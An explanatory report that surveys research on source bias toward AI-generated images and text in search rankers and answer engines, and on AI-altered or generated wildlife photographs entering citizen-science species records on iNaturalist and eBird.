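The researchers started with Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two standard collections of photographs in which every photograph has five captions written by people. For each photograph, they used a language model to merge the captions into one description, then generated several images from it with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They kept the image that an image-recognition model scored as most similar to the photograph, which gave each photograph an AI-generated counterpart showing much the same scene.

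Five people then compared photographs with their AI-generated twins. On Flickr30k, they judged the photograph more relevant to the caption in 46% of pairs, the AI image in 14%, and the two equal in 40%. The split on MSCOCO was almost the same. A ranker that matched their judgments would therefore put the photograph first more often than the AI image.

The team mixed the photographs with their AI-generated counterparts and tested six models that match text to images, using the captions as search queries. The table gives the percentage of queries for which each kind of image came first. For the remaining queries, the top result was a picture of something else.

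| Model | Flickr30k: photograph first | Flickr30k: AI twin first | MSCOCO: photograph first | MSCOCO: AI twin first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| NAAF | 21.9 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 29.9 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | 20.5 | 44.1 |

FLAVA is an outlier, with a very strong preference for AI images. It did about equally well when it searched only photographs or only AI images, so the preference doesn't simply come from understanding AI images better. Among the other five models, the AI twin's lead was never more than six percentage points, and BEIT-3 showed almost no bias for first place. The gap usually shrank further down the list. On Flickr30k, for example, ViLT put slightly more photographs than AI twins in its top five. Most of these models do have the bias,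 but it typically gives AI images a modest advantage for first place.

Some of this advantage could come from the study's design. Xu and colleagues gave the generator a description that included the content of the caption later used as the query. A generated picture may contain little beyond what the description mentions, while a photograph of a dog on a beach also shows whatever else was there. People did not judge the AI images more relevant, which counts against this explanation. Even if the design does contribute, the same overlap between prompt and caption occurs on the real web when someone types "baby peacock" into a generator and then uses those words as the caption.

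### What causes the bias, and can retraining remove it?

Xu and colleagues express the bias as a relative difference, where "real" and "AI" are the scores for photographs and for AI images:

relative difference = 2 × (real − AI) / (real + AI) × 100%

A negative value means that AI images rank higher. For VSE, trained and tested on Flickr30k, the value for first place was −10.4%. As the researchers replaced more of the training photographs with AI images, the bias grew and the model became worse at finding photographs. They warn of a vicious cycle in which AI images rank higher, enter more training data and then rank higher still. The experiment tested only the effect of training on AI images. The rest of the cycle is a prediction that depends on whether companies train their rankers on images those rankers already place high in the results.

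To remove the bias, the team changed how VSE learns. For each caption, they subtracted the photograph's relevance score from its AI twin's:

Δs = score(caption, AI image) − score(caption, photograph)

The training process could penalize the model whenever Δs was positive. With a 50% chance of a penalty, the relative difference for first place shrank to −1.4% on Flickr30k, and from −13.5% to −1.4% on MSCOCO. The model also got better at finding photographs, perhaps because training on near-identical twins helped it distinguish finer details. Raising the chance to 60% shifted the bias toward photographs, which then led by 31% on Flickr30k and 45% on MSCOCO. The method also needs an AI twin for every training photograph, and the team made all of its twins with the same generator.

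Like CLIP, the model that LAION used to filter image-text pairs, VSE scores how well a text vector and an image vector match. Xu and colleagues looked for the cause of its bias toward AI images by comparing the vectors it gave those images before and after retraining. The changes were similar across pictures of very different things, which suggests that the original model had been adding a similar component to all of their vectors. They then added that component to the vectors of the photographs and ran the original model again. The relative difference for first place went from −10.4% to +17.9%, so the photographs now ranked ahead of the AI images.

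That is good evidence that something common to AI images raises their scores, at least in this model. Xu and colleagues compare it to a watermark that people can't see, but they didn't identify what in the pixels produces it. Some of it may be visible. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) found that real and AI-generated images often get different automatic scores for quality, beauty, noise and sharpness, but it did not test whether those differences affect search rankings.

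*Generative Ghost* (2025) ran a similar test on video search and found that the model favoured AI-generated videos, and that this bias was stronger when its training data contained more of them. Both the appearance and the motion of the videos contributed to the bias, and a similar retraining method reduced it. *A Training-free Synthetic Data Selection Method for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that AI images usually match their text closely, as measured by CLIP.

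None of these experiments tested whether a ranker would prefer an AI image that is wrong. The closest evidence comes from *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), which used CLIP to score AI-generated pictures of flutes. Three that were obviously wrong to a person scored 0.285, 0.265 and 0.263. Among real flute images from an existing collection, a score of 0.249 was enough to reach the top 30%. CLIP gave the AI pictures high scores for matching the word "flute" despite their mistakes, and a ranker might favor a picture of a blue chick for the same reason.

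It is unknown how much of this applies to Google, because the models in these experiments compared only a query and an image, whereas Google also uses the page's text and many other factors. Source bias may have raised the peacock images slightly in the results, but the captions and copies could have put them at the top without it.

### Did Google demote AI images in January 2025?

The report that Google had begun ranking AI images lower started with a LinkedIn post by Zack Notes, whose video game Animal Matchup attracts visitors through AI-generated pictures. His traffic from Google's image search fell sharply in late January 2025, while his ordinary search traffic held steady. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Image Search Down Ranking AI Images?* (2025) reports that owners of other sites with AI images then told him their image search traffic had fallen on the same date. Kane Jamison,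 who also works with AI images, had noticed several apparent changes since the previous autumn. He said that for a few searches there was "nothing good to replace them", which fits the idea of a data void.

A shared date suggests that Google changed something. But the people who contacted Notes had all seen a drop, and Google could have demoted their sites for another reason, such as publishing many similar pages. Search Engine Roundtable's author uses AI images at the top of almost every article and saw no drop. Engage Web's *Is Google down ranking AI Images in search* notes that Google has not confirmed any change.

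Google's demotion of AI-generated images in image search is plausible but unproven. According to Safari Digital's *Are AI Images Bad for SEO?*, Gary Illyes of Google said in August 2025 that AI-generated images do not directly affect SEO, the practice of improving a site's place in search results. He may have meant only that Google doesn't penalize a page for containing them, which leaves open how the images themselves rank in image search. Resoneo's analysis describes Google as judging whether an image comes from AI, but Google could use that judgment for labels alone.

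Kagi, a smaller search engine, openly ranks AI images lower. Its *AI Image Filter for Search Results* explains that Kagi demotes images from websites with a high proportion of AI-generated content, because no method identifies individual AI images precisely enough. This rule would probably demote the blog with the false Bosch, which contained dozens of AI-written articles with AI pictures. It would be less likely to demote an AI image of a blue peacock on a fact-checking site. Applied to a stock library that is half AI images, it would also demote the real photographs.

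Google itself has experimented with putting AI images in its search results. In July 2026 it announced image generation for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, according to Southern's *Google Adds Image Generation To AI Overviews, Revamps Images* (2026). The following month, the recipe site Inspired Taste complained on X that Google was showing generated pictures for recipe searches. Google called this a small experiment and stopped it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews With AI-Generated Images In The Wild (Test Paused)* (2026).

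## How search rankings and AI answers come to rest on generated text

An answer engine writes from the pages that its search step returns, so a generated page can affect an answer only if it ranks high enough to be returned. Pages generated to suit a search easily rank that high. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found that generated pages filled more than two thirds of the top ten results when they made up half of the available pages. The answers stayed about as accurate as before.

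### How a ranker scores a page

BM25 is the most widely used formula for ranking pages by keyword. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, write a page's score as a sum over the words in the query:

score = Σ log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)] × (k + 1)f / [k(1 − b + bL/A) + f]

N is the number of pages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words have a smaller n and so count for more. The word occurs f times on the page, L is the page's length, and A is the average page length. The constants k and b are often set to about 1.2 and 0.75.

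Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages, of which 100 contain "baby" and 10 contain "peacock". For the query "baby peacock", the first factor is 2.2 for "baby" and 4.5 for "peacock". On a page of average length, the second factor is 1 for a word that occurs once, 1.57 for three occurrences and 1.96 for ten, so each repetition adds less than the one before. On a page twice as long, three occurrences give only 1.29. A bird keeper's page that always uses "peachick" instead of "peacock" scores zero for "peacock", however good its information is.

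Language-model rankers compare meanings, so they can match "peachick" to "baby peacock". One kind, the dense retriever, turns the query and the page into vectors and scores how well they match, much as CLIP does with an image and its text. Another kind, the re-ranker, processes the query together with each page on a shortlist and estimates how well the page answers it. Re-ranking takes more computing, so a ranker that needs less usually produces the shortlist.

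A page written for one particular query tends to do well in keyword matching, vector search and re-ranking. It repeats the searcher's words in a fairly short text, which raises its BM25 score. It stays on one subject, so its vector is likely to be close to the query's, and it answers the question directly, which helps with a re-ranker. For a query about chicks, a bird keeper's article that doesn't discuss them until its ninth paragraph, after housing and feed, is at a disadvantage in all three, even if its information is better.

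### A thousand searches with generated pages added

Yu, Kim and Kim started with 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with human-checked answers. For each query, they collected ten pages from Google's top results. They counted all these pages as free of AI text, although some may have been AI-generated.

GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then wrote twenty articles for each query. The prompt told it to act as a specialist in search optimization. It compiled each article from a random selection of the originals and worked in distinctive keywords from them. The team added one article per query at a time, so each query's pool grew from ten pages to thirty. At each step they measured three rates:

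- The pool rate is the generated share of all the pages available for a query.
- The exposure rate is the generated share of the ranker's top ten.
- The citation rate is the generated share of the pages that a language model cited when it wrote an answer from the top ten.

The team ran the whole experiment with BM25 and again with GPT-5-nano as the ranker.

| Pool rate | BM25: exposure | BM25: citation | Language model: exposure | Language model: citation |
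|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 45% | 53% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 76% | 79% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 80% | 82% |

Generated pages would fill much of the top ten even if the ranker picked pages at random, because the pool contains so many of them. Comparing the odds that a page is generated in the pool and in the top ten corrects for this. When 50% of the pool is generated, the odds are 1 to 1 in the pool and 68 to 32, or about 2.1 to 1, in BM25's top ten. At 67%, they are 2 to 1 in the pool and about 4.2 to 1 in the top ten. The odds roughly double in both cases, so a generated page was about twice as likely to be shown as an original. With ten pages of each kind, for example, BM25 showed an average of 6.8 generated pages and 3.2 originals.

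With the language-model ranker, a generated page was 3.2 times as likely as an original to be shown at a pool rate of 50% and twice as likely at 67%. At 33%, the ratio was 1.5 for BM25 and 1.6 for the language model. At that rate, neither ratio could have exceeded 2, because the top ten had to include at least five of the ten originals.

The experiment doesn't establish source bias, because the generated pages and the originals differed in quality. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked every page against the known answer and judged 67% of the generated pages correct, compared with 52% of the originals. A ranker that chose at random among the correct pages would show generated pages about 1.3 times as often as originals. Keywords and a tighter focus probably explain much of the generated pages' remaining advantage.

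The effect may also be smaller in a real search engine. Google used signals such as links to help rank the original pages near the top, but the experiment's rankers used only the text. The pools were also artificial, because every added page was written for the exact query being tested.

### Stable accuracy, fewer independent sources

As the generated pages took over, answer accuracy went from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language-model ranker. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so either change could be due to chance. Accuracy probably held up because an article compiled from several pages is more likely to contain the answer than any one of those pages.

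Yu and colleagues call the process "retrieval collapse" and describe two stages. In the first, well-written generated pages dominate the results and sources become less diverse. In the second, poor or malicious pages get into the results and damage the answers. The word "collapse" is too strong for what they measured. They inferred the loss of diversity from the share of generated pages, without counting how many different sites or claims remained. They also tested the two stages with separate sets of pages, so the experiment doesn't show that the first leads to the second. The experiment had no feedback loop either, because GPT-5-nano always worked from the originals rather than from its own earlier articles.

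Still, the first stage involves a loss, because agreement among pages is weak evidence if eight of the top ten are compilations of the same ten originals. Suppose one bird site gives the wrong incubation period for peafowl eggs and five generated articles repeat it. A reader finds six pages that agree, but only one is an independent source. A reader or an answer engine that treats this agreement as confirmation would accept the wrong figure.

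Average accuracy on questions with settled answers is a poor test for this problem. The harm would appear when a fact changes and the compilations still give the old one, or when the original sites lose so many visitors that they stop publishing. The experiment tested neither case, since its originals stayed in the pool throughout.

### When the added pages are false

In a second condition, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the originals, then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. The judge still marked 38% of these pages correct, perhaps because some errors were unrelated to the question.

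These pages made up 14% of BM25's top ten when they were 33% of the pool, 24% when they were 50%, and 19% when they were 67%. With the language-model ranker, they never exceeded 0.1% of the top ten. BM25 also generally ranked them below the originals. When they were half the pool, an original was about three times as likely to appear in the top ten. BM25 can't check facts, so these articles most likely ranked lower because they lacked the keywords that GPT-5-nano had taken from the originals in the first condition.

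The model that wrote the answers also filtered out altered pages. Even with BM25, no more than 0.5% of the pages it cited were altered. Answer accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, perhaps partly by chance and partly because the altered pages had pushed useful originals out of the top ten.

Yu and colleagues describe the language-model ranker as resilient, but it probably wasn't recognizing falsehoods. Its top ten consisted almost entirely of originals, and the judge had found that 48% of those were not correct. It left out nearly all the altered pages, including the 38% that were correct. It may have been reacting to their clickbait style. The experiment did not include a harder test, such as an article compiled from real pages with one number changed, which someone planting false pages could easily produce.

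### Do rankers favour AI writing itself?

To test for source bias, researchers need generated text that is no more relevant than the human-written text beside it. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term, used Llama 2 and ChatGPT to rewrite existing passages without showing them any queries. The passages came from a collection of scientific abstracts and a much larger collection of Wikipedia passages, which only Llama 2 rewrote. People compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which, and judged the two versions equally relevant in 100% of the pairs of abstracts and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs.

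The team then mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran the searches. On the abstracts rewritten by Llama 2, the dense retriever ANCE ranked a relevant rewrite first for 24.7% of queries and a relevant original first for 15.3%. For the re-ranker monoT5, the figures were 39.7% and 19.7%. BM25 ranked relevant originals first more often than relevant rewrites, at 26.7% and 21.0%.

BM25 therefore favoured human text in this experiment and generated text in the one by Yu and colleagues. Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. They rewrote eight collections with Llama 3 and found that BM25 ranked human text higher in all of them when people had written the queries. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, that preference shrank in every collection and reversed slightly in three. What mattered was how closely a text's mix of words matched the query's. They measured the mismatch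 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where P(w) is the word's share of the queries and D(w) its share of the documents:

mismatch = Σ P(w) log[P(w) / D(w)]

The mismatch is zero when the two shares are the same for every word. The difference in mismatch between human and generated text correlated at 0.95 with BM25's preference. The prompt used by Yu and colleagues supplied keywords from pages that already ranked well for the query, so the generated articles probably matched it closely. Answer engines often write their own search queries, which may also match chatbot-written pages better than a person's query would.

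Later work has narrowed the claim about language-model rankers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the bias toward generated text in dense retrievers that had trained on queries and relevant passages from MS MARCO. Before that training, the retriever Contriever favoured human text, ranking an original abstract first for 27.7% of queries and a rewrite first for 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

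Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings toward generated text, but their first-place results are more mixed. These shifted toward generated text in five of eight combinations of model and collection. In the other three, a very strong initial preference for generated text weakened or disappeared. After training, generated text was ahead in seven of the eight.

A larger test supports the general pattern. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured generated text in every collection. Three others that initially had no such training favoured it in 16 of 42 pairs of retriever and collection, and in 38 after training on MS MARCO. The remaining five, all general-purpose models, had no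 common tendency. For example, BCE favoured human text in 12 collections, and GTE favoured generated text in 13.

It is less clear what the retrievers learn from this training. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that retrievers built on language models overrate text that is easy for such models to predict, as generated text usually is. Xion and Nejdl tested this idea with pairs of human and generated passages. If it were right, the passage a retriever found more predictable would usually have scored higher. It did so in about half of the pairs, as expected by chance, and in only 42% for Contriever on the abstracts.

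Huang, Bi and colleagues think retrievers learn a shortcut from the relevance labels in their training data. The passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words, and generated text differs from human text in the same two ways. Predictability alone explains very little, because its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03. The retrievers' vectors provide better evidence for a shortcut. In them, the difference between relevant and other passages points in a similar direction to the difference between generated and human text, and removing the shared component reduced the bias toward generated text.

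Source bias in text is therefore well established for retrievers trained in one common way, but not all language-model rankers have it. It may be hard to avoid without lowering ranking quality. The benchmark study *Cocktail* (2024), which ran more than 1,000 experiments, found a trade-off between the two.

### Ten rounds of retrieval

A ranker's preference could matter more if the answers became pages that it ranked later. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated this with 200 questions from each of four collections. Five language models answered every question, and the team added the answers to the search index. In each later round, the models used the search results to write new answers, which the team also added to the index.

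After the first round, generated documents made up 20% to 58% of BM25's top five results, depending on the collection, and 81% to 86% for the dense retriever BGE. By the tenth round, humans had written an average of less than 10% of the top 50 results across the search methods.

The simulation's design made that last result likely. Five models answering over ten rounds add about 50 documents per question, enough to fill the top 50, and each document answers exactly the question the team then searches for. The team added no new human writing. On the real web, people continue to publish and most generated pages are about something other than the question being searched, so the simulation gives little indication of how fast human text would disappear from real results.

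At first, the generated documents often improved retrieval accuracy. On one collection of trivia questions, the proportion with a correct answer in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. This measure then fell over the later rounds, by about a fifth on average on the two collections that Chen and colleagues report in most detail. The proportion of questions that the models answered correctly hardly changed.

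When the models knew an answer, the top results filled up with documents that repeated it. When they got it wrong, documents containing their errors outranked human-written documents with the correct answer. By the last round, the top five results almost never contained the correct answer to these questions, so searching could no longer correct the models. Overall accuracy stayed level because the models had already been getting these questions wrong.

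This problem is more serious than anything in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, where accuracy also held steady but the correct pages were still easy to find. The evidence for it comes from 2023 models such as GPT-3.5. *RAG Collapse* (2026) later simulated retrieval with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and also reports that responses collapse when a system retrieves articles it wrote itself. It does not test what happens when one model retrieves another's articles, which is probably more common on the web.

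### What answer engines cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity as ordinary users see them. They submitted 712 English queries on health, politics and the environment, most of which real users had put to similar systems. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram's detector classified 3,056 of those, or 16%, as AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos treat this as a minimum because the detector missed nearly a third of the articles in a test on sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

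Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. The ChatGPT figure is probably too low, because it matches the number of flagged pages divided by all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't get. If about 73% of the pages ChatGPT cited were readable, as in the whole sample, its share would be 10%.

Most of the flagged pages came from sites that appeared only occasionally. The detector flagged at least one page on 1,754 sites. Two thirds of those sites had exactly one flagged page, but a few had many more. The detector flagged all 62 pages cited from iere.org and all 28 from factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool. It also flagged 61 of the 520 cited Reddit pages and 44 of the 1,078 from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers.

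The audit shows that answer engines cite generated pages, but it doesn't show whether they favour them, which would require a comparison with the pages they could have cited and didn't. The whole-web estimates for English pages, which run from 10% to about a third, are only a rough substitute. The 16% falls within that range, so answer engines could be either favouring or avoiding generated pages. Results from laboratory rankers can't settle the question either, because answer engines choose sources in their own ways. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in Google's AI-written summaries did not appear in the first page of results beside them.

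Above all, nobody checked whether the flagged pages were wrong. They could include a PubMed Central paper reporting a sound experiment, whose authors had a chatbot improve their English, as well as a health page on an unknown site with an invented dosage.

An AI answer can be wrong even when its source is accurate. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split Google's summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them, usually because the page didn't contain the claim. The quality of the source made little difference to how often this happened.

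## Fake and altered photographs in species records

A fake image of a peacock chick in search results misleads the people who see it. On a citizen science platform, where members of the public record the plants and animals they find, a fake or altered photograph can also become scientific data. Biologists use these records to map where species live and check whether their ranges and seasons are shifting. One platform, iNaturalist, holds more than 610 million images.

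### From upload to research data

An iNaturalist user uploads a photograph with a date, a place and often a suggested species. Other users confirm the identification or propose another. If at least two people agree on the species and the other information is in order, the observation becomes "research grade". Observations with poor evidence become "casual". If licences allow it, iNaturalist shares research-grade observations with the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which pools species records from around the world.

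People who agree on an identification settle which species a picture shows, but they usually can't check whether the animal looked the way it does in the picture.

Birdwatchers use the platform eBird to submit lists of the birds they saw on an outing. Their photographs go into the Macaulay Library, an archive at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. According to eBird's policy on altered media, hundreds of scientific papers have used material from the archive. The archive also supplies training data for Merlin, an app that suggests a bird's name from a photograph or a sound recording.

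A single photograph can be important to a species record. Science Friday's *How One Photo Of A Flower Reignited A Species Debate* describes how McKenzie searched iNaturalist for plants of the genus *Monarda* in northern Mexico and found one picture, from the mountains of Durango, that he identified as *Monarda mexicana*. As far as he knew, nobody had documented that species since 1952.

Researchers also use details that the photographer wasn't trying to record. *INQUIRE-Search* (2025) gives the example of a picture that was taken to show that a bird species was present but also shows the bird feeding. An edit to such details can therefore spoil a record even if the species is still recognizable.

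### An oriole becomes a blackbird

The epaulet oriole, a black South American bird with yellow shoulders, is common in Brazil. Someone photographed one there and asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. The tool added features of the red-winged blackbird, a North American species. The photographer uploaded the result to iNaturalist, where it appeared to be Brazil's first red-winged blackbird.

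Ryan reports in *The Creatures Born From Code* that reviewers caught the mistake and the platform hid the image. Nothing in the press coverage suggests that the record reached research grade, GBIF or any training data. If two users had accepted the identification, though, the record could have gone to GBIF as a blackbird thousands of kilometres outside its range.

In July 2026 the ecologist Alexander Lees and colleagues, including iNaturalist staff, described the case in a *Nature Ecology & Evolution* commentary, *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*. They also gave Google's Gemini 3 a different photograph, a Macaulay Library picture of an epaulet oriole, with the prompt "make this look better". The caption, which eBird reprints, describes the result as almost perfectly resembling a red-winged blackbird. Lees and colleagues expected it to fool both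 expert ornithologists and identification software, but the caption mentions no test of either.

Ordinary editing software changes the brightness or colour of the pixels in a photograph. A generative editor produces a new picture based on the photograph and the prompt, and fills in any detail the photograph lacks with something likely. 果壳's *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), an article from a Chinese popular science site, suggests why the oriole turned into a red-winged blackbird. Red-winged blackbirds are numerous, tame and striking, so photographers have taken far more pictures of them than of epaulet orioles. Lees and colleagues also thought this might be the reason, though nobody outside Google can check Gemini's training data.

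果壳 tried similar edits with several unnamed AI tools. One photograph showed a black kite from behind, with its head hidden. When asked to make the photograph clearer, two tools added a head, so the bird seemed to be facing the camera but lacked the pale patches under a kite's wings. Two tools were also asked to bring out the eye of a sooty-headed bulbul, which has a dark brown iris. One made the iris yellow and the other made it red. When given the species name, one tool improved the eye but extended the red patch under the tail down the legs.

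Changes like these can be hard to notice. In one of eBird's examples, an AI tool "enhanced" a photograph of a Grasshopper Sparrow holding food. The tool removed the food, generated a new lower bill and added a dark stripe beside the throat, which many sparrows have but Grasshopper Sparrows don't. A researcher studying the species' diet would lose the observation even if everyone still identified the bird correctly.

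### Animals that never existed

Other pictures do not show a real animal. In November 2025, someone posted a photograph on a Scottish birding site of a willow tit at a bird feeder in northeast Scotland, where the species is extremely rare. Lees noticed its deformed feet and beak and concluded that AI had generated the whole bird.

Kris Anderson, a mantis specialist, found a harder case on iNaturalist. A user had uploaded a picture of a dead leaf mantis, an insect that resembles a withered leaf, supposedly from a forest in Malaysia. The insect had the general features of its genus, *Deroplatys*, but Anderson didn't recognize its head shape, antennae or markings. The unfamiliar features could have meant it was a new species. Anderson concluded that the picture was AI-generated, and iNaturalist no longer shows it.

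This was the second invented mantis that Anderson had documented. In *Synthetic Species in Practice*, Anderson (2026) reports that the first had impossible anatomy, while the second was much more plausible. Two pictures can't establish a trend, but they fit the general improvement in image generators. Lees and colleagues also asked Gemini to generate a red-winged blackbird from scratch, specifying the pose, background and focal length of the lens. The only flaw they pointed out was that the bird might have fewer than the usual 12 tail feathers.

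In an earlier survey, reported in *Revisiting the debate*, Campos, de Oliveira and colleagues (2023) showed nine AI-generated images of animals to 621 people from universities and the general public. On average, they rated six of the nine as real. A camera-trap-style image of a white leopard with horizontal stripes convinced 82% of them, and only 3% called it completely false. The survey included no genuine photographs, so it didn't measure how well people can tell real photographs from generated images. It also didn't test the experienced naturalists who review unusual records.

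Judging from experience, Lees thinks retouching is probably much more common than passing off a wholly generated animal as a sighting. This is plausible, because far more people want a sharper photograph than want to invent a bird. Retouching can also be easier to correct. A reviewer who sees the original oriole photograph can fix the name and keep a good record, but with the generated mantis there is no real sighting to keep.

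### How to read the count of 1,400

Users have flagged about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, or roughly two in a million. About 600 of those flags are for fully generated images, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*, and the other 800 or so are presumably for altered photographs. That split fits Lees's view, especially since a subtle edit is harder to spot than an invented animal.

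The total covers only the images people noticed, so it is not an estimate of how many such images exist. iNaturalist has about 14,000 if users notice one in ten, and 1.4 million, or 0.2% of its images, if they notice one in a thousand. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Some flags may also be mistaken, as a user points out in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum. Many of the 610 million images date from before AI editing was common, so the share among recent uploads must be higher than the share overall.

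At the time of the forum discussion, iNaturalist's list of AI flags ran to 12 pages, and its list of copyright flags, mostly for images taken from elsewhere, ran to 422. The AI flag was newer and less well known, and copying may be easier to prove because a reviewer can find the original. Still, stealing a photograph takes less effort than generating a convincing one, so it could well remain the more common form of cheating.

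Measuring how common fake or altered photographs are would require a random sample and the original camera files. iNaturalist has asked experienced users to check a sample of 1,000 observations for accuracy, and hoped to increase that to 10,000. If 0.2% of images were altered, the smaller sample would contain about two and the larger about twenty. Checkers who saw only the uploaded versions could still miss most of them.

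### Can reviewers catch them?

Many iNaturalist users are less worried than Lees. In the forum discussion *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, one of them argues that a convincing picture would fool an experienced identifier only if the date suited the species, the background suited the place, and the observation fit with the user's other uploads. A morel in October, for example, would prompt a closer look because most morel species fruit at other times. Another user objects that Anderson's first article describes one AI-generated observation and offers no evidence of a wider problem. People could always upload false locations, but few do because they have little to gain.

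Hoaxes are also much older than AI. In the early 1700s the London chemist James Petiver described the Charlton brimstone, a yellow butterfly with a blue moon on each wing. Carl Linnaeus, the founder of modern biological classification, included it in a 1763 book. The Danish entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius later examined the specimen and found that somebody had painted the moons onto a common brimstone.

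This history is only partly reassuring, because the butterfly stayed in the scientific literature for decades. Users in the same forum discussion mention two more frauds that took decades to prove: rare birds that dealers falsely claimed to have collected in Britain, and rare plants that a botanist had placed on the Scottish island of Rum. Honest mistakes can last just as long. ZME Science reports that the Liberian greenbul, which conservationists listed as critically endangered based on a few sightings and one specimen from the 1980s, was never a separate species.

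Reviewers are most likely to catch an error that makes a record surprising. The altered oriole got attention because it would have been the country's first record of the species. If the tool had turned it into another common Brazilian bird, few people would have had reason to ask for the original. The same goes for the photo in which the Grasshopper Sparrow's food disappeared. Requiring extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims protects well against false range extensions, but does little against plausible errors in ordinary records.

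Expertise also varies between groups of species. Many skilled observers can check bird photographs, but a fake in an obscure group of insects may go unnoticed until one of a few specialists sees it. Anderson has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist, and few of the site's users could have recognized that the mantis was wrong. Taxonomists, the scientists who describe and classify species, are scarce. According to Nautilus, Sweden had only one fish taxonomist when the fish specialist Kullander was a graduate student. If fakes in obscure groups become common, checking them will take time from people who already have too much to identify.

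The clearest example of a doubtful photograph entering species records also involves a fish. In 2020 someone posted a picture of what looked like a goblin shark, a rare deep-sea species, on a Greek beach. Scientists included it in a 2022 paper on new Mediterranean records. Other experts pointed out that details such as the gill slits and body proportions were wrong, and the scientists retracted the record in 2023. Campos and colleagues, who describe the case, don't attribute the picture to AI. Experts caught the problems only after publication, and the goblin shark is famous enough to attract plenty of scrutiny.

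### What the platforms allow

iNaturalist and eBird both treat photographs as evidence, and their rules are similar.

| | iNaturalist | eBird and the Macaulay Library |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and normal colour adjustment | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI noise reduction | Allowed | Only at very low levels that add no detail |
| AI upscaling, removing a branch, replacing the sky | Not allowed | Not allowed |
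| Sketch made in the field | Allowed in small numbers | Suggested if there is no photograph |
| Fully generated image | Any user can flag it, which hides the image and makes the observation casual | Staff and reviewers tag it "Artificial", which removes it from public view |
| Real photograph with too much editing | Users vote that it is inaccurate, which can make the observation casual | "Over-edited" tag, but the photograph stays public |

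eBird applies the "Artificial" tag to real photographs too, if the editing has gone so far that they no longer reliably show the animal. The Grasshopper Sparrow would qualify. Both platforms generally start with a friendly explanation, and repeated or deliberate violations can lead to suspension on iNaturalist or to eBird hiding a user's records. iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* asks people who flag a picture to assume that its owner meant well.

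The platforms differ most on noise reduction, which removes the speckles from photographs taken in poor light. iNaturalist accepts AI noise reduction, while eBird warns that even the default settings of many tools are likely to add false detail. Smartphones apply some of this processing automatically, and iNaturalist tells its users not to vote against a photograph for that reason alone. Users also disagree about which AI edits are acceptable. In another forum discussion, *AI edited vs AI generated images*, one user argues that removing a background with AI should be acceptable because it adds no details to the animal.

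Marking an observation as casual keeps it out of the research data that iNaturalist shares with GBIF, according to Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography*. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and eBird admits that its curators could find the altered sparrow very hard to detect.

Lees and colleagues want platforms to authenticate images and check their metadata, the information a camera stores with each file. They also call for detection software and better education for contributors, according to Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research*. Education wouldn't stop hoaxers, but it looks like the most promising of these for retouching, since most people who retouch photos aren't trying to deceive anyone and could upload the original instead.

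The camera settings and dates in a photo's metadata are easy to fake, and a user in the forum discussion about Anderson's article reports that iNaturalist's upload process strips out a newer, tamper-evident kind of metadata. For a surprising record, asking for the unedited file is simpler than checking metadata, and Campos and colleagues recommend that scientists obtain it along with the exact place, date and time. *Synthetic Species* (2026), the first of Anderson's two articles, calls for the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to ban AI-generated images from taxonomy. A ban could deter scientists from using them to describe new species, but it wouldn't affect casual uploads.

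### Could altered photographs spoil identification apps?

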